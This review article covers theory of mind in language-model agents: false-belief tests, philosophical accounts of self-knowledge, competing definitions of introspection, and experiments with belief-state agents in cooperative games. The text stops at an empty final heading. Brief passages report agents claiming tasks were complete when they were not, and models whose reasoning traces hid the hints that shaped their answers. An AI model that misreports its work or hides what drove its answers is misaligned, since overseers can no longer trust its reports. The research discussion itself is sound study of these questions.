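# Theory of mind in language model agents, and whether it lets them assess themselves

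## Theory of mind, self-assessment and introspection

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and intentions to oneself and others, and to use them to predict or choose actions. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1970s, and computer scientists have recently given the same kinds of tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of that work examines whether a model can work out what others believe or know, such as what a character in a story believes or what a teammate has seen. But an agent that can reason about what a colleague knows might also be able to reason about itself, and judge what it knows, what it is likely to do next and whether it should ask for help.

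Judgements of that kind are self-assessments, however the agent reaches them. Researchers disagree about whether they ever amount to introspection, partly because they define it differently. In its broadest sense, introspection is self-assessment that depends on the agent's own internal states and not only on evidence open to others. An agent can assess itself well without introspection, just as a chess player can estimate her chances of winning from her published rating, which anyone else could also use.

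### The false-belief task

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a version of the Sally-Anne task, the classic test of theory of mind. Sally puts a sandwich on a table where both she and Anne can see it, then leaves the room. Anne moves it under the couch. The experimenter asks where the sandwich is and where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The right answers are "under the couch" and "on the table". Someone who cannot separate Sally's belief from the facts will answer that she will look under the couch.

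The task involves a first-order belief, which is about the world (the sandwich is under the couch), and a second-order belief, which is about what someone believes (Sally thinks the sandwich is on the table). There can be more levels (Anne thinks that Sally thinks that the sandwich is on the table), and language models of 2023 did worse as the number of levels increased. Many psychologists start counting one level later and call Sally-Anne a first-order task, so a "second-order" task in their papers involves a third-order belief as defined here.

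It is unclear what passing a theory-of-mind test shows about a model. Hu and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, solved 75 per cent of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. Other researchers made models of that generation fail by changing details that would hardly affect a person's answer, such as the material of an object in the story. Hu and colleagues trace the disagreement to two ideas of what it is to "have" a theory of mind. Suppose that people see an action A and infer the mental state M behind it by some computation f, while the model infers M′ by a computation f′. Some researchers want to know whether the model infers the same mental state as people do (M′ = M), and others whether it uses the same computation (f′ = f). To show how different these questions are, Hu and colleagues imagine a robot that would pass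 the mirror test, in which a child or animal shows that it recognises itself by touching a mark on its own head. The robot would recognise nothing, because it only follows a single rule: if a red dot enters the sensory field, move an arm to the forehead.

Later models have done better, but the question remains open. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), reports that frontier models match human performance on many tests of theory of mind, but that small changes of format still cause errors. For example, a model may give the false-belief answer to a story that looks like a false-belief task, even when the character's belief is true. The textbook also distinguishes literal theory of mind, which is saying correctly what someone believes, from functional theory of mind, which is behaving accordingly. Models are less reliable at the functional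 kind, which agents need.

### Agents, forward passes and reasoning traces

A language model agent is a language model in a loop where it observes, chooses actions and often exchanges messages with other agents. Van Duijn and colleagues describe it as the model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that assembles each prompt, runs the tools the model calls, returns the results to the model and stores notes. These notes may include a belief state, an explicit record, usually text, of what the agent takes to be true and what it thinks others believe.

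Such an agent constantly needs to assess itself so that it can notice what it does not know, decide when to check a fact, and recognise when a task is finished. Van Duijn and colleagues mention agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the computer system showed otherwise. Psychologists describe the skill these agents lacked as a loop between monitoring and control, in which a person gauges their own uncertainty or progress, then changes course, asks for help or stops. This loop can fail when a model carries information about how reliable its answer is but does not use it to decide what to do next.

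How a model could get information about itself depends on how it produces text. The network converts the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations or hidden states, passes these through many layers, and outputs probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. One such run is called a forward pass, and it has no written intermediate steps. To write a sentence, the system repeats the run for every token, adding each new token to the input.

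A reasoning trace uses the same mechanism for a different purpose. The model writes text to itself before it answers or acts, and later passes take that text as input. The model can therefore spread a calculation that is too long for one pass over many, recording intermediate results in the trace. Anyone with the transcript, including a second model, can read the trace, whereas reading the activations requires access to the network's internals.

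Those activations can hold information that the text does not yet show. Van Duijn and colleagues describe work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in which researchers found internal features for candidate rhyme words at the end of a couplet's first line, before the model had written any of the second. Suppressing the planned word changed the second line. A model that could report its planned rhyme at that moment would give readers information they could not find in the text, unlike a model that repeats "this should rhyme with *rabbit*" from its own written trace. So a self-report given in a single forward pass is a different kind of evidence from one given after a page of written reasoning, even when the words are identical.

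### Four accounts of how we know our own minds

Philosophers and psychologists have long argued over whether people know their own minds the same way they know other people's. Each position suggests a different pattern of success and failure in a language model. The predictions below are extrapolations, since none of the theorists were considering language models.

#### Inference

Adults generally assume they know their own thoughts directly and infer other people's. Gopnik (1993), in *How we know our minds*, argued from work with children that this assumption is wrong. Many three-year-olds are consistently mistaken about psychological states they were in moments earlier, and they have similar trouble with other people's states. At about four, they start to treat minds as things that represent the world, which changes how they understand both themselves and others. Gopnik suggests that the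 feeling of seeing into one's own mind is like an expert's feeling of simply seeing an answer that they in fact infer.

In one experiment, an adult shows a child a tube of Smarties, which are sweets, tips it to reveal pencils, and closes it again. The adult then asks what the child thought was in the tube when she first saw it. About 70 per cent of three-year-olds wrongly say "pencils". By some estimates, children start attributing false beliefs to others between three and four, but to themselves only between four and five, the opposite of what we would expect if self-knowledge came first.

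The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The Smarties question is about a past belief, so a child who could see her present mind perfectly would still need memory to answer it. Both this question and the Sally-Anne question also require the child to set aside what she now knows. Children could fail both because they find that hard, whatever method they use to know their own minds.

Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, takes the inferential account further. He compares four views of how reading other minds relates to knowing one's own. Three of them allow introspection of propositional attitudes, which are states with a content, such as believing that it is raining or intending to leave. He defends the fourth, that we know our attitudes by turning our mindreading on ourselves. In a text for the National Humanities Center (2011), he allows one difference: a person has sensory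 evidence about herself that others lack, such as her inner speech and visual imagery, though she still has to interpret it. He accepts some startling consequences, including that hardly any kinds of propositional attitude are conscious.

If a language model knows itself only in this way, its accuracy about itself should rise and fall with its accuracy about others. It should be wrong about itself where a well-informed observer would be. Its closest equivalent to inner speech is its reasoning trace, so it might assess itself more accurately than an observer who hasn't read the trace, but it should have no advantage over one who has. Training that improves its theory of mind should also improve its self-assessment.

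#### Simulation

By contrast, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2006), as summarised by van Duijn and colleagues, holds that we use our own mind and body as a model of other people. We imagine being in another person's situation and infer from this what that person feels and thinks. This works only if we can tell what we ourselves think or decide in the imagined situation, so self-knowledge has to come before knowledge of other minds.

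A model that understood others by simulating them should predict itself at least as well as it predicts others, and its mistakes about others should tend to make them too much like itself. It would predict a near copy of itself well and a very different system badly. In the Sally-Anne task, it would predict that Sally goes to the couch if it failed to set aside its own knowledge of where the sandwich is. Van Duijn and colleagues doubt that simulation in the full sense applies to language models, since it presupposes a body and a mental and emotional life of one's own. But they see a partial parallel in how a model produces text as a character, much as a person takes up someone else's perspective and says what they would say.

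#### A separate monitor

In *Reading One's Own Mind*, Nichols and Stich argue that people use one set of processes to detect their own mental states and another to work out the mental states of others, so either set can be damaged while the other stays intact. They suggest that this may have happened in certain cases of schizophrenia and autism. Other researchers think the evidence from autism counts against independent systems, and propose a single mechanism that has one kind of access to the self and another to other people.

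Damage is much easier to study in a network than in a brain, since an experimenter can disable a component and run the same test again. If a model has a separate monitor, some intervention should impair its reports about itself but not its answers about Sally's beliefs, and another should do the reverse. Finding only one dissociation would be weaker support, because the unaffected task might just have been easier. The model should also be able to report accurately some things about itself that an equally able observer with the same text could not.

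#### Transparency

On the philosopher Alex Byrne's (2018) transparency view, a person asked whether she believes that it is raining considers whether it is raining, rather than looking inward. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) group this view with the inferential account because both make self-knowledge indirect. But the transparent method, unlike the inferential one, doesn't work on other people, since considering whether it is raining doesn't reveal what a man in a windowless room believes.

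A language model could follow this procedure with very little theory of mind. To say whether it believes that Paris is the capital of France, it only has to answer the question about France and put "I believe" in front. It would probably report its current beliefs reliably, but when asked about its past mistakes it would give its present view, just as the three-year-olds do when they say "pencils". The procedure would also be little help in explaining why the model chose an answer or predicting what it will do under pressure, since no fact about France settles those questions.

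Different accounts could be true of different kinds of state in the same model. It could detect its own uncertainty with something like a monitor, report its beliefs transparently, and guess at its motives as a stranger would. We can therefore learn little about one kind of state from experiments on another.

### Reasons made up after the fact

There is good evidence that people guess at their own motives. In classic experiments that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that the experimenters could show were not the causes. Psychologists call such reports confabulation. The speaker need not be lying, because she takes a plausible explanation for a memory or an observation. Similarly, Singh and colleagues cite research from 1997 which found that people can judge how well they have memorised something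 from shallow cues such as familiarity, without access to the memory itself.

This fits the inferential account very well. If people interpret their own behaviour as they would a stranger's, they should misidentify its cause whenever the true cause is one that nobody would think of. But it does not refute the rival accounts. Someone who believes in a separate monitor can say that its function is to detect beliefs and desires, not the causes of choices, which people have to guess.

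Language models produce similar reports. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which the correct answer came first in every worked example in the prompt. The models then favoured the first option, but when they explained their answers, they generally cited the content of the question and didn't mention the pattern. In later experiments, researchers planted hints in the prompt, and models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. Reasoning traces are therefore sometimes poor evidence of how a model reached its answer.

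Language models also present a complication that people do not. A model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including countless descriptions of what it is like to think, hesitate or compose, so it can fluently describe an inner process that never took place.

### Three definitions of introspection in language models

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it. The description had six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and the last included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model cannot do. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the description most plausibly came from mimicking human writers.

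They propose that a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They call this definition lightweight because it drops the traditional philosophical requirements that access to one's own states be immediate and better than anyone else's. Suppose a model reads its own output and correctly infers its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Under this definition it has introspected in a minimal way, because the setting shaped the words that led to the report.

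Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this account of introspection is too broad. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He reads it and correctly says he has a fever. His internal state caused the reading and the reading caused his report, yet nobody would call it introspection. They add that people want introspective models because such models could reveal things that outside evaluation would miss, and a model that only interprets its own output is in the same position as an outside evaluator.

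Song and colleagues require introspection to involve privileged access, meaning information about oneself that an equally able observer with the same outside evidence does not have. They define a process as introspective if it yields information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge could run using no more computation. A process can meet this definition without being very reliable. In their tests, models guessed their own sampling temperature no better than other models did.

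Researchers can easily credit a model with privileged access by mistake. To test whether a model can read its own activations, some experimenters sort sentences into two groups according to the model's hidden states, show it some labelled examples, and ask it to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. On one version of the task, a simple classifier given only the numerical codes of the input words, before the network had processed them, matched or beat the model. On another, they sorted the sentences by a direction in the hidden states that had no connection with meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have got by always choosing the more common label. The model could therefore have done the original task by noticing what the sentences were about, without reading its activations.

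Whether a self-report counts as privileged access also depends heavily on what the third party can do. Suppose a model silently works out how it would answer a question and reports one property of that answer, such as its first letter. An observer who has only the prompt cannot match this, but one who can also put the question to the model and read its reply can do so with about the same amount of computation. Singh and colleagues accept such self-simulation as privileged access. Song and colleagues' definition, read strictly, excludes it, although the evidence they cite for privileged access in models trained to predict themselves includes an experiment that self-simulation could explain.

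Singh and colleagues think that even real privileged access falls short of introspection in the strong sense. A language model uses hidden states in everything it does. When it judges that a film review is hostile, it draws on internal representations, but nobody thinks it is introspecting on them. They therefore also require self-monitoring, in which one internal state represents something about another internal state of the same system, such as "my answer was produced by guessing". They compare this to programming, where any program uses the values it has in memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions.

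Accurate self-reports cannot establish that a model monitors its own states. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a hidden state passes a threshold. The rule could be reliable without monitoring anything, much as the robot with the red dot recognises nothing. In their tests, open models could not reliably distinguish a concept planted in their activations from one that a prompt had pushed them towards, even when they were given a way to report the prompt's influence.

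Evidence about how the mechanism works would persuade Singh and colleagues that a model is monitoring itself. A state that represented "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and later steps should use it, for instance to hedge an answer. Researchers should also be able to separate the state from its usual trigger, by producing large activations without tampering and by tampering without producing large activations. Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for self-monitoring, partly because philosophers do not agree on what makes one state a representation of another.

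The definitions give different verdicts on the same behaviour:

| What the model does | Accurate report caused by the internal state | Privileged access | Privileged access with self-monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that it read its poem aloud | No | No | No |
| Correctly infers its sampling temperature from its own text | Yes | No | No |
| Silently works out its answer and reports the first letter | Yes | Yes, against an observer who has only the prompt; doubtful against one who may query the model | No |
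| Reports tampering when activations pass a threshold | Yes | Yes, against an observer who cannot see the activations | No |
| Represents its own answer as a guess and hedges because of it | Yes | Yes, if the input does not already reveal the guess | Yes |

### Whether theory of mind can support introspection

A model that applies theory of mind to its own transcript is similar to the model that infers its sampling temperature. Comșa and Shanahan would count it as introspective whenever its self-assessment is correct for the right causal reason, and they say that their definition matches accounts of human introspection based on an "internally-directed theory of mind". Under Song and colleagues' definition, the model is not introspecting unless it has evidence that an observer lacks. An unshared reasoning trace might count as such evidence, but only until someone shares it.

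The requirement of self-monitoring complicates matters. A model that concludes "I was guessing" from its own transcript has arguably represented one of its own states as a guess, but it has no special access to that state. Silent self-simulation involves such access but doesn't represent the state as anything. Singh and colleagues ask for both together, and theory of mind can supply at most the concepts, such as *guess* or *belief*, that a monitor would need to describe what it found.

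Some philosophers would exclude self-directed theory of mind from introspection by definition. Under the first-person condition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a process is not introspection if it produces knowledge of one's own mind and of others' minds in a similar manner. Carruthers can accept this condition and keep his theory that people know what they believe and intend by interpreting themselves. On his account, self-knowledge of such attitudes consists in self-directed theory of mind, so a model that managed it well would be doing what people do. Requiring privileged access to beliefs before granting a model any self-knowledge would set a standard that, if Carruthers is right, people themselves meet only to the extent that inner speech and imagery give them extra evidence.

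Song and colleagues' practical complaint still holds, but how much it matters depends on who wants the information. An auditor trying to discover what a transcript conceals gains nothing from a model that can only interpret the transcript. But an agent deciding mid-task whether to hand a question to a teammate can benefit, because correctly inferring that it does not know the answer is as useful to it as learning this through introspection, and there may be no observer available to make the inference for it.

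## A search team whose agents keep written records of beliefs

*Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether three language model agents would play a text game better if each kept a written belief state. Knowing what their teammates knew was an advantage in the game. During play, the researchers also asked each agent what it knew, what its teammates knew, and what its teammates thought it knew.

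### The game

The agents, called Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, search five connected rooms for five hidden bombs. Each bomb has one to three phases, each with a colour, and the agents defuse it by applying wire cutters of the right colours in the right order. Alpha has red and green cutters, Bravo green and blue, and Charlie blue and red, so no agent has all three. Each phase is worth 10 points, and the maximum score is 90. In each round, an agent can move to an adjacent room, inspect a bomb to learn its colour sequence, or apply a cutter. It can also send a message. The game ends when the team has defused every bomb, when 30 rounds have passed, or when the agents get stuck repeating themselves.

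An agent sees the contents of its own room, the score, and its teammates' locations and tools, but not what its teammates do or find. If Bravo inspects a bomb in Room 3 and keeps quiet, Charlie can tell that Bravo is in Room 3 but not that Bravo now knows the sequence. Messages go to both teammates and appear in their next observation. Since the agents take turns, a reply usually arrives a round later.

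A simple program connected the models to the game by describing the game's state in stock sentences, finding the agent's chosen action by keyword, and returning an error message if the action was impossible. The models were the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo (which Li and colleagues call ChatGPT). The prompt had space for only the rules and the previous two rounds, very little by today's standards. An agent that had inspected a bomb in round 3 could no longer read about it in round 7.

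### Writing and updating the belief state

To make up for this, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 agents keep a page of notes under fixed headings and rewrite it after every observation. They supplied the first version to show the format. It listed the agent's name, the round and score, what the agent could see, where its teammates were, which rooms were connected, the location and sequence of each bomb, who had which tools, and which actions were available. Anything the agent had yet to discover was marked "unknown". Li and colleagues gave no rules for updating the page, so the model had to work out what each observation changed.

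No heading covered what a teammate knew. Apart from the rules it repeated, the page contained only first-order beliefs about rooms, bombs, tools and positions.

One of the paper's examples, in which Alpha goes to Room 5, shows how an update works:

1. Alpha tells the team that it is moving to Room 5 to help with Bomb 3, and chooses that move.
2. The program carries out the move. If Room 5 were not adjacent, it would return an error message instead.
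3. Alpha's next observation describes what is in Room 5 and where everyone is. Charlie, who was in Room 5 earlier, is now in Room 6.
4. Alpha rewrites its belief state, putting the new information under its own observation, its teammates' locations and the bombs.
5. The new belief state stays in the prompt, and Alpha reads it when choosing its next action.

Li and colleagues then asked Alpha whether Charlie knew the current contents of Room 5. GPT-4, playing Alpha, said no, because Charlie had moved to Room 6 and knew only what Room 5 had contained before. They also asked whether Charlie was aware that Alpha knew the contents. Alpha said yes, because it had told the team it was going to Room 5. Neither answer was in the notes, so Alpha had to infer both from who had been where and who had told whom.

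### How well the teams played

Li and colleagues ran three trials for each team of language models and compared them with three teams that used no language models. In the first, a central planner that knew the whole map directed all the agents, which shows roughly how fast the game can be finished. The second used MAPPO, a reinforcement learning method, and had trained for 45 million steps. The third acted at random.

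| Team | Score | Rounds taken | Valid actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 43 | 30.0 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.3 | 71.8% |
| GPT-4 with belief state | 90 | 12.3 | 86.1% |
| MAPPO | 90 | 11.0 | – |
| Central planner | 90 | 6.0 | – |
| Random | 38 | 30.0 | – |

With the belief state, GPT-4 took less than half as many rounds and came close to the trained team without any practice. Its share of invalid actions also fell by half. ChatGPT barely beat random play, whose scores had a standard deviation of almost 15 points. Li and colleagues planned a ChatGPT team with a belief state but report no result for it, so their experiment does not show whether a belief state would have helped a weaker model.

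The improvement has simpler explanations than theory of mind. The notes preserved facts that would otherwise have dropped out of the prompt after two rounds. They also repeated the map, the tools and the permitted actions just before the agent chose an action, and Li and colleagues think this repetition helped. Without the notes, agents tried to walk to rooms that weren't adjacent, searched for bombs the team had already defused, and announced the sequences of bombs nobody had inspected.

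Later work suggests that the short memory mattered a great deal. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models on games such as Wordle and Twenty Questions, giving them either the full history or only a belief state that they rewrote at each step. The models generally did worse with the belief state alone. In the worst cases, success fell by 58 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 17 per cent for Gemini. The models left things out, drew wrong conclusions from new evidence, or recorded moves that had never happened, and these mistakes carried over from one belief state to the next. So a written belief state helps a great deal when an agent would otherwise forget what happened, but it is a poor substitute for the full history when the agent can reread it.

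### What the agents knew about themselves and each other

After each action, Li and colleagues asked the agents three kinds of questions, which they call introspection, first-order theory of mind and second-order theory of mind. First-order questions are about what a teammate knows, and second-order questions are about what a teammate thinks the agent knows. In the terms used earlier, these involve second-order and third-order beliefs, respectively. Human annotators who could see the whole game marked the answers, considering whether the teammate was in the room at the time, had been there before, or had received a message about it.

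| Question about | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with belief state |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent itself knows | 79.0% | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| What a teammate knows | 41.9% | 60.0% | 80.1% |
| What a teammate thinks the agent knows | 11.6% | 64.3% | 69.4% |

The belief state helped at every level, and even on the hardest questions GPT-4 was right nearly 70 per cent of the time. That result is hard to judge because the questions are all yes-or-no and Li and colleagues do not report how often the right answer was yes, so we can't compare the agents with one that always gives the same answer. ChatGPT's 11.6 per cent is far below what it would have scored by tossing a coin. Either it kept giving the same wrong answer, or the annotators also marked it down for giving bad reasons.

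The agents had most trouble when a message was false. In one game Alpha told the others it was moving to Room 8, which it could not reach. Asked whether Charlie was aware that Alpha knew the contents of Room 8, GPT-4 with the belief state replied that Charlie might assume Alpha would find out eventually. It missed the fact that Alpha had never got there and didn't know the contents at all. So a question that was ostensibly about Charlie went wrong partly because the agent lost track of itself. (The annotator's model answer gets confused too, and twice says Room 5 instead of Room 8.)

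Newer models are much better at tracking who knows what, though apparently still not as good as people. A 2026 forum post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, describes a rerun of part of FANToM, a 2023 test in which a model reads a group conversation that people join and leave. On the strictest measure, which requires every question about a scenario to be answered correctly, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, compared with 12.3 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 87.5 for graduate students. The comparison is rough because the rerun used a fifth of the original scenarios and a different grading method. In one error similar to those Li and colleagues saw, Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that a latecomer knew what the others had said before he arrived.

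### What the questions about the agent's own knowledge measured

Li and colleagues label their four easiest questions "introspection", but these questions test very little of what the word usually means. Two of them are "Do you know the sequence of bomb 2?" and "Do you know the current contents of room 5?" Anyone with a log of the game could answer them. For example, Alpha knows the contents of Room 5 if it is standing there or someone has just told it what is there. By Song and colleagues' standard, a correct answer is evidence of introspection only if the agent draws on something that an observer with the same log lacks. Li and colleagues did not test whether another model could answer just as well from Alpha's log.

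The annotators could also credit an agent with knowledge it no longer had. Suppose Alpha inspected a bomb in round 2, but by round 9 nothing in its prompt mentions the bomb's sequence. An annotator reading the full log might decide that Alpha still knows the sequence. The annotator would then mark Alpha wrong for admitting it didn't know, and right for claiming it did. Li and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that their marking assumes agents process information as a rational person would, and they suggest using each agent's own belief state as the answer key instead. That would account for forgetting, but the agent would then only have to copy from its notes to be marked right.

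Much of the improvement from 80.0 to 97.2 per cent probably comes from agents copying their notes. An agent whose notes describe a bomb's sequence as "unknown" can repeat that entry to say that it doesn't know the sequence, without examining its own mind.

### Adding teammates' beliefs to the record

Li and colleagues proposed that agents should also write down what their teammates know. *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for simulated household tasks. If Alice sees Bob holding a banana, she adds "Alice BELIEVE Bob HOLD banana" to her record. If Bob messages her that he found an apple in the bedroom, she adds "Alice BELIEVE Bob BELIEVE apple IN bedroom". Wang and colleagues count from zero, so they call this second entry a first-order belief. Alice then predicts what Bob will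 do, and messages him only if their beliefs or plans seem likely to conflict.

With GPT-4o, a pair of these agents averaged 52 steps per task. Writing the beliefs in ordinary prose instead of symbols raised this to 55, and removing the part that updates beliefs and makes predictions raised it to 68. Keeping the beliefs up to date therefore mattered much more than writing them in symbols. But the part that Wang and colleagues removed also predicts the state of the house and decides when to talk, so we cannot tell how much of the difference came from modelling the partner.

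### Adding belief-desire-intention records and a logic checker

Kostka and Chudziak (2025), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, separated some of these ingredients. Their agents can have two private sections in their notes:

- **Beliefs on Others** is the theory-of-mind part. The agent writes what it expects its teammates to do, judging by their roles and what they have done so far.
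- **Internal Beliefs** follows the belief-desire-intention model, an older approach to designing software agents. Such an agent has beliefs about the world, desires (the goals it wants to reach) and intentions (the plans it has settled on). Kostka and Chudziak's agents write down their observations, the needs they anticipate and their plans, taking their expectations about teammates into account.

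A logic checker examines the Internal Beliefs before the agent acts. The system translates them into Answer Set Programming, a language for stating facts and rules, and a program called Clingo looks for a set of conclusions that satisfies them all. No such set exists if, for example, an agent has written that it is in both district 2 and district 3, but a rule allows it only one location. The system then finds a minimal group of conflicting statements, and a language model explains the problem in plain English. The agent can revise its beliefs and resubmit them, with up to three attempts.

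The agents have to keep a city supplied. One carries food, one medicine and one security, from a supply district to three others. In each turn an agent either moves to a neighbouring district or delivers, and each has seven turns. If R(d, r, t) is the stock of resource r in district d at turn t, then without a delivery

R(d, r, t + 1) = max(0, R(d, r, t) − 10).

Each district starts with a health of 100. It loses nothing in a turn when its food stock is at least 20 units, 5 points when the stock is between 10 and 20, and 10 points when it is below 10. A district with 25 units of food and no deliveries therefore loses 0, 5, 10 and 10 points over four turns. The team's result is the average final health of the three districts.

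Kostka and Chudziak tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with neither section, with each section alone, and with both. They give the median scores only in a bar chart, with 95 per cent confidence intervals, and did no formal significance tests. GPT-4o did well in every condition, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as good. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored low throughout, and GPT-4o mini usually scored in between. Llama 3.1 8B did best with Beliefs on Others alone, but got worse when it also had to write Internal Beliefs.

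The paper's account of the weaker models is not entirely consistent. Kostka and Chudziak write that GPT-3.5 Turbo improved with the extra sections, but elsewhere they write that its smaller size may have led to greater "cognitive load". This is a conjecture, since the experiment did not measure cognitive load. They also observe that less capable models often predicted their teammates wrongly and then coordinated badly.

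Wrong predictions are a more concrete explanation than cognitive load. Once an agent has written a guess about a teammate into its notes, it plans around that guess, and the notes feed into its Internal Beliefs. The checker tests only whether statements are consistent, so it passes a false prediction such as "The medical agent will go to district 3" unless that contradicts something else. The system also never scores such predictions against what the teammate then does. Whether the extra section helps or hurts therefore depends on how well the model predicts. A model that already does well, like GPT-4o, has little room to improve.

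The task may also require little theory of mind. Each agent carries a different resource, so none can take over or duplicate a teammate's work. The published formula covers one resource at a time and doesn't specify how shortages of several combine. If the losses add up, an agent needs its teammates' reports about districts it can't see but can largely ignore their plans. The experiment also always paired the Internal Beliefs with the checker, so it can't separate the benefit of keeping a record from the benefit of having it corrected.

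### What an agent can learn about itself from its notes

An agent with a belief state can usefully assess itself by looking up what it has seen, what it has yet to find out and, in Kostka and Chudziak's version, what it was planning to do. If it finds "unknown" next to Bomb 2, it can infer that it should look for the bomb or ask a teammate, but so can anyone else who reads the notes.

In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an agent that uses separate models to write and read its beliefs. The writer lists claims about the world and labels each on a seven-step scale from "confirmed" to "unknown". The reader chooses actions from the goal, the list and the latest observation, without access to the earlier history. Both start as copies of the same small model and train together. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the pair completed 79.3 per cent of a set of text-adventure tasks, compared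 with 74.0 per cent for the same model trained to choose actions directly. The labels also became more accurate as evidence accumulated during a game. They are a form of self-assessment because they express the writer's confidence in its claims, and a separate model can use them just as the writer could.

The language model does not have to write the record itself. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) proposes that a separate program calculate the probabilities by Bayes' rule and give the model only the result, so the model could look up beliefs recorded as its own without having helped form them.

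Notes about the world are a less reliable guide to what the agent will do. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three cases where it walked into a wall, they asked it separately whether that direction was blocked, and it correctly said yes. Anyone with only that answer, including the model itself, would have predicted a different move.

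## Agents that test guesses about their partners

In *Hypothetical Minds*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) built an agent that compares its guesses about a partner with what the partner does next, which Kostka and Chudziak's system never did. After every encounter, the agent writes several guesses about the partner's strategy, predicts the partner's next move from each, and keeps the guesses that led to accurate predictions. The best model tested in the paper was the November 2023 version of GPT-4, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but a newer model could run the same procedure.

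### Scoring hypotheses by their predictions

The procedure is easiest to follow in Running With Scissors, a video-game version of rock, paper, scissors. Two players walk around a map collecting yellow, purple and blue boxes, which stand for rock, paper and scissors, and either can start a duel by firing a beam. The payoff depends on each player's mix of colours. Neither player can see the other's collection, so the agent has to work out what its opponent played from the payoff and its own collection. If the agent held three rock, one paper and one scissors and lost about 2.3 points, the opponent probably held mostly paper.

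After each duel the agent goes through five steps:

1. The language model estimates what the opponent played.
2. The program checks this against what each hypothesis predicted before the duel, and raises or lowers the hypothesis's score.
3. The model writes a new hypothesis about the opponent's strategy from the history of their duels. It sees the best earlier hypotheses with scores above zero, and can refine or repeat them.
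4. The model predicts the opponent's next move from the newest hypothesis and, separately, from each of the five with the highest scores.
5. The model chooses a move that would beat the predicted one. Another part of the system turns this choice into a route around the map.

The scores follow a rule that the psychologist Robert Rescorla published in 1972 to describe conditioning in animals. Each hypothesis starts with a score V of 0. After a duel, r is +1 if its prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong, and the program calculates

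δ = r − V

V ← V + αδ

Here δ is the prediction error, the difference between how well the hypothesis did this time and how well it had been doing. The learning rate α, which Cross and colleagues set at 0.3, determines how far one result moves the score.

Suppose the agent has just played rock, and has two untested hypotheses about its opponent. One is that the opponent always plays paper. The other, which is newer and happens to be true, is that the opponent plays whatever would have beaten the agent's last move. The agent follows the newer hypothesis for three rounds:

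| Round | Agent's previous move | Opponent plays | "Always paper" predicts | Its new score | "Beats my last move" predicts | Its new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | Paper | 0.30 | Paper | 0.30 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | Paper | −0.09 | Rock | 0.51 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | Paper | −0.36 | Scissors | 0.66 |

The first round doesn't distinguish the hypotheses because they predict the same move. In the second round, "always paper" is wrong, so its prediction error is −1 − 0.3 = −1.3 and its score falls by 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.39. The true hypothesis has a prediction error of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so its score rises by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

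A hypothesis counts as validated once its score reaches 0.7. After n correct predictions in a row the score is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, so a new hypothesis needs four. The agent then stops writing new hypotheses and plans with the validated one alone, which cuts calls to the language model from eight per duel to two. A single wrong prediction always ends this reliance on one hypothesis, because it lowers even a perfect score of 1 to 0.4. A hypothesis that is right 85 per cent of the time averages a score of 0.7 in the long run.

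Cross and colleagues describe the procedure as an approximation to Bayesian inference, in which the probability of a hypothesis depends on how plausible it was beforehand and how well it predicts the evidence. The score stands in for how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence. Its prior plausibility comes from what the language model has learned about likely strategies, and from showing the model the hypotheses that have done well. The approximation is rough because the score treats every prediction as either right or wrong and gives more weight to recent duels, though this weighting is useful when opponents change strategy during a game, as some do.

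### How well the agent played

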